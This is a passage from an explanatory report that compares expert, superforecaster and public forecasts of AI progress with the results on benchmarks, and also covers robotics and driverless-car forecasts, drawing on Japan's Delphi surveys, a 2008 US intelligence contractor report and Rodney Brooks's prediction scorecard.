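| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the probabilities of AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, their average would be 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand. The questions were not independent, because the same few language models raised the scores on all of them. Even so, the superforecasters' result is hard to explain by bad luck.

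AI systems also improved on their Olympiad result the following year. In 2025 every model failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, but in 2026 several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Whether the experts knew more or were more hopeful

The experts may have forecast AI more accurately because they knew more about it, or because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The tournament's climate questions point to the second explanation. Both groups expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more.

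| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports.

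Knowledge of recent results did matter on at least one question. In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had already scored 50.3%, so their forecast implied that a gain of five points over the next two years was very unlikely. Steinhardt concludes that they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time. The AI experts apparently knew about it, and their median forecast for 2024 was 80% in the final stage.

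Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), much more than the 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of forecasters. A median cancels out errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, which is why the superforecasters' combined probability for Olympiad gold was still only 2.3%.

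### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute designed its next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to fix several faults of earlier surveys. Since June 2025 it has asked the same people five or six questions roughly once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three rounds.

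The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Fewer than half work in computer science or at AI companies, so "expert" has a wider meaning here than in the surveys of machine-learning authors. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

For quantities such as a test score, each panellist gives a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, so the organisers can measure both how unsure each person is and how much people disagree. In the early rounds, individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation. Panellists see past data and detailed resolution criteria before they answer, and explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The scoring rules, like Brier's, reward people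 for stating what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Murphy and colleagues also compared the experts who answered with those on the original list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the list. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the list. When the team gave more weight to under-represented groups, its main results barely changed. However, weighting can't fully replace missing people, and employees of these companies are the most likely to know what unreleased models can do.

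One of the events in the panel's long-range forecasts has already happened. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

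The 60% forecast for 2040 gets a respectable score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. This score doesn't reflect most of the error, because the event happened within about 16 months. If the experts had assumed an equal chance in every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant only about 8% by November 2026.

### The panel's forecast of time horizons

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel about METR's time horizons for software tasks, using the stricter standard of 80% success. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

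METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'.

The growth rates that the medians imply help to explain this. About 8.4 months separate 20 April from the end of the year.

| Source of the estimate | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
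|---|---|
| Experts' median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 hours |
| 1.5 hours, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 1.5 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 7.6 hours |

The experts and superforecasters gave almost exactly what METR's long-run trend would have given. In effect they ignored the faster growth of the previous two years. (METR measured both trends at 50% success, and the calculation assumes that horizons for 80% grow at the same rate.)

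The panel's longer-term forecasts, of when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, were more cautious than either trend. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so the faster trend would get there around January 2027 and the slower one around September. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030, the horizon would have to double only about once every 39 months. The two medians needn't come from the same people, but together they imply a sharp slowdown that hadn't begun.

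The year-end forecast may still turn out roughly right. The 27-hour horizon that METR's researchers reported in November was for 50% success, on new tasks. If horizons for 80% success are five to ten times shorter, as the OECD's team estimated, the equivalent 80% horizon would be 2.7 to 5.4 hours. Mythos also doubled the record in a single release, and when growth comes in jumps, a forecast that looks far off can seem reasonable six months later.

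The panellists did react to events. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The AI Digest survey

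The best evidence that forecasters don't always expect progress too late comes from a survey of people who already expected it to be fast. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in the 2023 survey gave an even chance of this by 2047.

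The questions covered five benchmarks. Some respondents also gave ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
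| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

(RE-Bench is scored so that 1 is the level of human experts.)

The forecasts were very good on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On average, the forecast ranges contained the result 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have. This is far better than the Hypermind record and shows that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead.

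However, the overall forecast was accurate partly because it combined answers given before and after a jump in the FrontierMath record. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

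The OSWorld question is the one closest to multimodal AI. A model typically looks at screenshots of a desktop and uses the mouse and keyboard for tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Respondents with low forecasts often argued that language models lacked the multimodal skill this requires. Those with high forecasts thought more engineering effort would solve the problem. The second group came closer, since the result was nearly 13 points above the median forecast.

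But the result does not prove that models had learned to interpret a screen well. Epoch AI notes that they can do much of OSWorld by typing commands instead of using the graphical interface. The test's maintainers also altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of the instructions after that, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live web data. Epoch AI first put the year's best score at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, and the count of ranges in the table may be based on the lower figure.

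### Specialists, superforecasters and trend lines

Steinhardt ranked the forecasts of MATH and MMLU that different groups had made in 2022. He put Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. The tournament's questions were about 2024, so in 2023 he judged its forecasts against Metaculus's newer one. A result should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. The outcomes later confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters.

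By 2026 the order of the two groups had partly reversed. The panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, and to outperform nearly all professionals at desk work by 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They had also changed their view of AI's impact more than the experts had. Superforecasters are chosen for their record in geopolitics, where things usually stay as they are, so it makes sense that they began too cautious about AI and then adjusted. The panel's "experts" also include many economists and policy specialists, although Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between professions.

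Both groups have struggled to beat simple forecasting rules. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, and the median of the whole group did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions favoured such rules, because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But assuming no change would have failed on the MATH benchmark.

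Extrapolating trends works worst on benchmarks that are new or nearly solved. In 2021, MATH had almost no past results to extrapolate from. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents to the AI Digest survey extended a steep rise up to the practical ceiling of about 90%, but progress slowed before then. The Epoch AI analyst, who follows such tests for a living, had expected FrontierMath to end 2025 clearly above 50%, and admits to having read too much into o3. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many respondents hadn't extrapolated, reasoning instead that the tasks looked hard or that companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores.

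So a trend line is a good place to start, and forecasters who depart from it should have a specific reason. Experts who expected a slowdown in time horizons may have had such a reason, but their median forecasts alone don't show it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, started from the trend in her January 2026 forecast, which was still slightly low.

Forecasters haven't always expected progress too late. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress too early. The large errors about text and mathematics came in forecasts of the period after that, when language models improved very quickly. They may not continue if progress slows.

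### Whether benchmarks overstate useful ability

Skeptics can accept all these results and still deny that experts were wrong about anything important. Benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers work hard to raise their scores. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a version of this objection that Epoch AI largely endorses. He says models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. RE-Bench is supposed to track whether AI can do AI research, but its problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

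The objection is weaker for mathematics. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and nobody had an answer to the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. In these cases the test comes very close to measuring the ability itself.

Revenue is another measure of progress, since customers have little reason to pay for high benchmark scores alone. AI Digest's respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They underestimated revenue even though they were more confident about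 AI than almost anyone and predicted the benchmarks well.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because companies may buy AI tools for benefits that never come. Still, it is some evidence that more than test scores ran ahead of expectations. The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

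The objection is stronger for computer use. Someone who wants an assistant to book travel or file expenses needs it to work on unfamiliar websites with almost no mistakes. A score of 72.6% on short desktop tasks, many of which a model can do by typing commands, is little evidence of whether it can do that. An expert who said in early 2025 that reliable office assistants were years away could have greatly underestimated OSWorld scores and still have been right about the assistants.

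### How much of the evidence is multimodal

Forecasts from the four projects can be compared with what happened on 13 different measures of ability, counting MATH and MMLU once each. Only three of these measures involve pictures or video.

| Measure | Result compared with the forecast | Main difficulty for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Something Something v2 | 2.3 points higher | Small gap, inside the forecasters' range |
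| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 3.8 points lower | Measures resistance to deliberate tricks |
| OSWorld | 12.6 points higher | Models can do much of it without looking at the screen |

None of the 13 involves speech or requires a model to generate an image or a video. The contests are therefore strong evidence that forecasters expected progress in text and mathematics too late, but they provide almost no evidence about whether forecasters made the same mistake with vision and audio.

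The researcher surveys are better evidence on that point, since AI reached more of the sight and speech milestones by early 2023 than the 2016 respondents had expected. But there were only five such milestones, and if they were independent and about equally likely, a count that high would happen by chance roughly one time in nine. The 2022 respondents gave dates for video and transcription that were years too late, which is stronger evidence. Officials adjusting expert forecasts for multimodal models should probably move them earlier, but by less than the record on mathematics would suggest.

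## The view that experts expect robots too early

In 2016, the researchers who thought top-level theorem-proving was decades away also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by late 2021, but no robot could by then. Some roboticists think this is the usual pattern, and that people who are too cautious about software are too optimistic about machines that have to work in a kitchen or on a street. The forecasts that test this view go back much further than the surveys of AI researchers, and include a 2008 American intelligence report, Japanese government surveys that began in 1971, and many predicted dates for driverless cars.

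### The American intelligence report of 2008

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, hired SRI Consulting Business Intelligence to identify civil technologies that might strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. The contractor's analysts narrowed 102 candidates to six, including service robotics (robots that work outside factories). The resulting report, *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), gives the contractor's views, not an official US position.

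SRI built four scenarios for robots by varying how fast the technology would advance and whether governments and companies would keep paying for it.

| | Interest and funding weaken | Interest and funding hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Technology advances slowly | Niche Products: robots struggle to find enough uses to sustain a growing industry | Quasi-Autonomy: simple home robots become very popular, and cars with driver assistance are almost everywhere |
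| Technology advances quickly | Lost Patience: AI improves too late to excite investors, and the advances go into cars and electronics instead | Autonomous World: many robots look after old people in Japan, and driverless vehicles are commonplace |

Some of the scenarios include earlier dates. In Autonomous World, even a simple leisure robot can help with tidying and home security by 2020. In Niche Products, iRobot, the American maker of robot vacuum cleaners, faces so much Chinese competition that it sells its home-robot business in 2015.

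Neither happened on time. In mid-2026, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary home with its steps and clutter. iRobot kept its vacuum cleaners in 2015, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer.

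The Quasi-Autonomy scenario came closest to what happened. iRobot alone has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. The industry also grew larger than in the Niche Products scenario. The International Federation of Robotics (2025) and a German research institute track 944 companies that offer service robots.

SRI was less successful at identifying what would hold robots back. It thought most of the hardware was already available or would be by 2025, and that the key barrier was AI. By 2025 AI had advanced enormously and investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots, but nothing like the Autonomous World scenario had arrived. None of SRI's four scenarios combined strong AI and plentiful investment with robots that still couldn't do much in a home.

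Most of the direct judgements the contractor made outside the scenarios look good. It thought truly intelligent robots were unlikely by 2025, and it expected Chinese companies to compete effectively in home robots. It also thought terrorists might be using unmanned systems by 2025, and Islamic State was dropping explosives from small commercial drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. It was too hopeful about elderly care, where it thought robots could be working alongside people by 2025, particularly in Japan and South Korea. A few laboratories have shown robots that do one care task, but Brooks knows of none that can repeatedly help someone out of bed, wash them or get them to the toilet.

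SRI also saw an opportunity for the United States to go on leading the world in robotics. By the time of *Robotics for a Better Tomorrow* (2024), a national roadmap for the field, the country had fallen from fourth to tenth in the adoption of robots, and China had bought 52% of all the robots sold in the previous year. (The ranking began with industrial robots, whereas SRI was thinking mostly of military and domestic ones.)

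The Council's own *Global Trends 2025*, published that November, was bolder. Computerworld took it to mean that a smiling robot might be taking fast-food orders by 2025. Many restaurants now take orders by touchscreen instead.

This is mixed evidence for the view that experts expect robots too early. SRI's direct judgements were a good guide, except on care of the elderly, but Autonomous World, if read as a prediction, has not yet come true.

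### Japan's count of its own forecasts

Japan has the longest record of any country. Since 1971 it has asked experts about every five years what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. The surveys use a two-round Delphi method, and the published date for each topic is the median answer. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run them since the fifth survey in 1992.

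In 2009, twelve panels of experts went back over the first five surveys, which contained about 4,300 topics. They sorted the topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. About 70% were at least partially realised, according to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

A topic counted as partially realised if some of its contents had come about, or if it had been realised from some points of view but not others. Under this rule, a forecast that robots will lift and wash hospital patients could count as partially realised once robots can lift them. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey about twenty years after it was done.

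| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's success rate is 68% if partial successes count and 10% if they don't. Neither figure measures whether the experts got the timing right. NISTEP didn't compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year something was realised. The fifth survey also looked ahead to 2020, so some of its topics weren't due when the panels judged them.

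NISTEP later commissioned a new check of the surveys from the 1990s. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the checkers searched public sources for evidence that a topic had been realised, and sent experts questionnaires about topics that nobody could judge objectively.

Yokoo doesn't count robots or driverless cars separately. The closest field is transport, which had a low rate of success, as did energy. Information technology had a high rate of full success. One transport topic was a system to monitor and control traffic across a large city, which is a simpler problem than making a car drive itself there.

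| Survey | Forecast year for city-wide traffic control | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1983 | 12 |
| 1977 | 1996 | 19 |
| 1982 | 1997 | 15 |
| 1987 | 1998 | 11 |
| 1992 | 2003 | 11 |

The panels judged the 1982 version partially realised, but Yokoo lists traffic control among the topics still unrealised. By the ninth survey, experts were instead answering narrower questions, including one about automatic driving to make better use of expressways.

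Forecast dates also slipped repeatedly outside transport. The date for preventing the spread of cancer moved from 1993 in the second survey to 2007 or later in the fifth. But in the life sciences as a whole, the experts were often too cautious. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics with dates after 2010, and the panels found that 29 were at least partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where many topics also had distant dates, only one or two were realised early.

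Thirteen of the fifth survey's topics were partially realised more than five years early, and none was fully realised that early. Nine of the thirteen were in the life sciences and medicine, and none was about a robot or a vehicle. One was AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, which the experts had forecast for 2017. The panel judged this partially realised in 2009, which shows how generous that category could be.

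The Japanese record therefore gives the view some support. Japanese experts answering the same kind of questionnaire often expected advances in transport too early and advances in biology too late. But this evidence is about transport in general, and the counts don't show how accurate the robot forecasts were.

### A panel on housework

A more recent study, *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), reports forecasts specifically about work in the home that 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan made between September 2020 and June 2021. The team identified 285 candidates and sought similar numbers of men and women, and of people from universities, company research and business.

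The team used the Delphi method. In the first round, it interviewed ten of the experts to settle a list of 17 tasks. In the second, it told each expert how much time men and women spend on each task, and asked what percentage of that time could be automated in five and in ten years. The experts who gave the highest and lowest answers explained them in writing. In the third round, everyone saw the explanations and the group's results, and 57 of the 65 changed at least some of their answers. The answers moved closer together, but averaged over all the tasks, the most pessimistic expert still thought that 9% of the time could be automated within ten years, and the most optimistic thought 72%.

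| Task | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dishwashing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
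| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Escorting a child outside the home | 14% | 24% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average | 27% | 39% |

The five-year forecast period ended between September 2025 and June 2026. The percentages are hard to check exactly because the experts were estimating what technology could do, not how many households would buy it. Their definition of automation was also broad enough to cover any use of AI.

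The figures for shopping and services look reasonable because people can do much of this work online, and AI agents can now use a computer, though not very reliably. Household cleaning is plausible too, at least for floors, since robot vacuum cleaners and mops were already the world's most widely produced robots.

The estimates for manual work look much too high. For a household that spends half an hour a day on dishes, a 33% saving is ten minutes. To save that time, a robot would have to clear the table, load an existing dishwasher and put things away in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), companies that make humanoid robots plan to put them in customers' homes, but with a remote operator controlling them. That moves the housework to another person without automating it. The estimate for adult care has the same problem.

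The experts got the order roughly right. Their five-year figures average 40% for the three tasks about shopping and services and 28% for the other nine kinds of housework. But a 12-point gap is small, given that software can do the first group of tasks and the second mostly requires dexterity.

The forecasts varied considerably with who was on the panel. British men thought 34% of the time spent on domestic tasks could be automated within five years, while Japanese men thought 22% could. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in senior jobs do little housework and so see little demand for automating it. Experts from company research laboratories and start-ups gave a lower ten-year figure (35%) than academics (40%) or business people (42%). If the forecasts for physical tasks are too high, these experts, who build the technology, were the least wrong, although the groups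 were small.

The panel had instructions to consider only technical feasibility, but many members couldn't separate it from cost and social acceptance. Most of the written reasons for low estimates for care work were about acceptance, privacy and children's development. So some of the lowest figures in the table may reflect these concerns more than technical feasibility.

### Driverless cars

The best-known misses are about driverless cars. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks reproduces a 2017 chart of 20 dates that senior executives had given for self-driving cars. Eighteen of the dates were in 2025 or earlier, and none of those 18 predictions had come true by January 2026.

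Executives weren't the only people to get this wrong. In May 2017, the research firm RethinkX forecast that self-driving cars would account for 95% of US car miles by 2030. In its budget that November, the British government said it wanted fully self-driving cars on the country's roads by 2021. Moody's and IHS Automotive expected a more gradual change, according to Automotive Fleet's *Self-Driving EVs Will Dominate Roads by 2030* (2017).

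By 2023, forecasts had become more cautious. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that adoption of autonomous vehicles would be more gradual than people had thought, and that drivers of most new cars in 2030 would still have to keep their hands on the wheel. S&P Global Mobility ruled out widespread use for the next decade.

Driverless taxis then grew quickly in a few places. McKinsey's *Where to next?* puts commercial rides at more than 450,000 a week in the US and 250,000 in China. Waymo, the American leader, had about 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025. It opened in four more in February 2026, for a total of ten metropolitan areas, according to New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles*. It was aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

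These taxis are close to what engineers call level 4, meaning a car drives itself without a person ready to take over, but only in a set area and in suitable conditions. A level 5 car could go anywhere, and no company claims to have one. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) describes robotaxis as expanding within such limits, rather than as vehicles that can drive anywhere. People in 2017 mostly imagined a family car that could drive itself to any address.

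The taxis also need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, which they are built to treat as four-way stops. At some of them, cars sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked the streets. In May 2026 Waymo stopped or cut back its driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

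Experts are still fairly optimistic about robotaxis. The median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, according to Murphy and colleagues. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 8%, with a national fleet of 35,000. At the same number of trips per car, 20% would take about 87,500 cars:

35,000 × 20 / 8 = 87,500

That is nearly 48 times the roughly 1,800 cars that Waymo had in August 2025. To get there by the end of 2030, the fleet would have to double about 5.6 times in 64 months, or a little more than once a year. Waymo doubled its number of cities in about the first year of that period, so the forecast isn't absurd, but a single year of slow growth would make it very hard to reach.

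The outlook is much more modest for cars that people own. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts that only around 4% of new personal cars will have level 4 abilities by 2035, though it forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by then, mostly in China and the US. The 2019 researcher survey's forecast of a car that drives better than the typical driver isn't due until 2029.

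### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has tried more systematically than most critics to hold himself to account. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he promised to score them every January until 2050. He mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers at the time thought he was very pessimistic.

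The table gives some of his predictions about robots and driverless taxis, with his assessments from January and mid-2026.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something very similar, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | About ten cities |
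| Laboratory robot that takes a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Suction grippers much better, hands with fingers only slightly |

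Brooks concludes that he did pretty well but was a little too optimistic overall. If even a well-known pessimist who has built robots for decades expected them too soon, that seems like strong support for the view.

But "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right because they fail only if something arrives early. A person who said "not before 2028" about every robot in the table would have a perfect record so far. These predictions also aren't medians. When Brooks wrote that a home robot wouldn't appear in a laboratory before 2026, he wasn't giving it an even chance of appearing in 2026, and nobody can calculate a Brier score from his prediction.

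The taxi prediction is the one that went wrong, because its date was too late. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years before his date. He doesn't count it, because people in 2018 meant cars that drove without any human help, which is a fair reading of what the companies had promised. In mid-2026, however, he decided to count taxis with remote helpers towards the prediction about 50 cities, since the world had changed. If he applied the same rule to the earlier prediction, he would have to mark it as wrong.

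Brooks's explanation of why forecasts come out too early is more useful than his score. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people confuse processes that run at very different speeds:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Excitement about it can spread within months.
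- Going from a well-engineered product to mass use takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of use at scale.

Brooks's main example is driverless cars. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. A competition run by the US military's research agency in 2007 persuaded people that such cars might be practical. Brooks rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars on a Californian highway in 2012. In the summer of 2026, nearly forty years after the talk, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars there.

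Much of the delay comes from situations that a demonstration never includes. A company has to deal with thousands of them, each too rare to matter in a test drive. In 2025, for example, a delivery lorry was parked on the steep street outside Brooks's house, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its tail lift. A Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of it to protect the lorry driver, and it tried twice more before turning round, probably with help from a remote worker. He thinks any human driver would have understood at once that the lorry wasn't going to move.

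The delay depends a lot on where one starts counting. It took almost four decades from 1987 to reach a service that the public could use in San Francisco, but about twelve years from Brooks's ride in 2012. He likewise traces large language models back to models of neurons from 1943, although only about six years passed between the key paper in 2017 and general excitement in 2023. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

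His explanation also doesn't cover every miss. It works for forecasts of how widely a technology will be used, such as the share of miles that driverless cars will cover. But one working robot in one laboratory would have fulfilled the laundry forecast, so slow factories and cautious customers can't explain why it was too early.

### Counting the hits as well as the misses

Defenders of expert forecasts can reply that people remember the famous failures and forget the rest. A company that says its cars will drive themselves next year is also trying to attract investors and staff, so its promises are poor evidence of what a neutral panel would have said. A list of the robot and vehicle forecasts that can be judged now, excluding those made by companies, helps show how much these objections matter.

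| Forecast | Made by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truly intelligent robots by 2025 | US intelligence contractor, 2008 | None | Right |
| Terrorists may use unmanned systems by 2025 | US intelligence contractor, 2008 | Drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017 | On time or early |
| Chinese companies compete in home robots by 2025 | US intelligence contractor, 2008 | Chinese manufacturer takes over iRobot | On time or early |
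| Robots may help care for old people by 2025 | US intelligence contractor, 2008 | A few single-task demonstrations | Mostly too early |
| Robot folds laundry by late 2021 | AI researchers, 2016 | Not met by 2023 | Too early |
| Fully self-driving cars on UK roads by 2021 | UK government, 2017 | None | Too early |
| No door-to-door driverless taxis in a major US city before 2032 | Brooks, 2018 | Running by January 2025, with remote helpers | Arrived sooner |
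| A third of dishwashing time automatable by 2025 or 2026 | UK and Japanese panel, 2020–21 | Humanoids for homes still need operators | Probably too early |

The result is four forecasts that were too early and four that weren't. Adding the 18 executives' predictions would make it 22 out of 26, so the impression that everyone gets robots wrong does owe a lot to company promises. (The list is short, and the British date was a government's aim and not really a forecast. Japan's 70% success rate would add many more hits, but only for someone willing to count partial ones, and most of those topics had nothing to do with robots.)

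But the forecasts on the list that were too early all involved machines that had to handle objects, touch people or drive on ordinary roads. Of the four that held up or were too late, one was that something wouldn't happen and another was about business competition. The other two were about drones, which flew through open air, and taxis, which run in areas that a company has chosen and mapped, with people on call. An official should probably assume that robots for homes and care homes will arrive later than experts predict, but has much less reason to do so when a machine's maker can choose where it works.

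Forecasters may now be overcorrecting by expecting robots too late. The industry leaders in McKinsey's latest survey lengthened their timelines again while driverless taxis reached hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Brooks had seen many promises fail, and his taxi prediction was several years too late.

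## Whether multimodal models will end the lag in robotics

Past delays in robotics are a good guide to the next ten years only if robots keep improving as slowly as before. Several companies expect faster progress because engineers now build robot software on multimodal models that have already learned about the world from the web. According to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), industry leaders at Davos in January 2026 agreed that the core technical groundwork for such machines was largely complete, though experts there thought home robots needed further advances.

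### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

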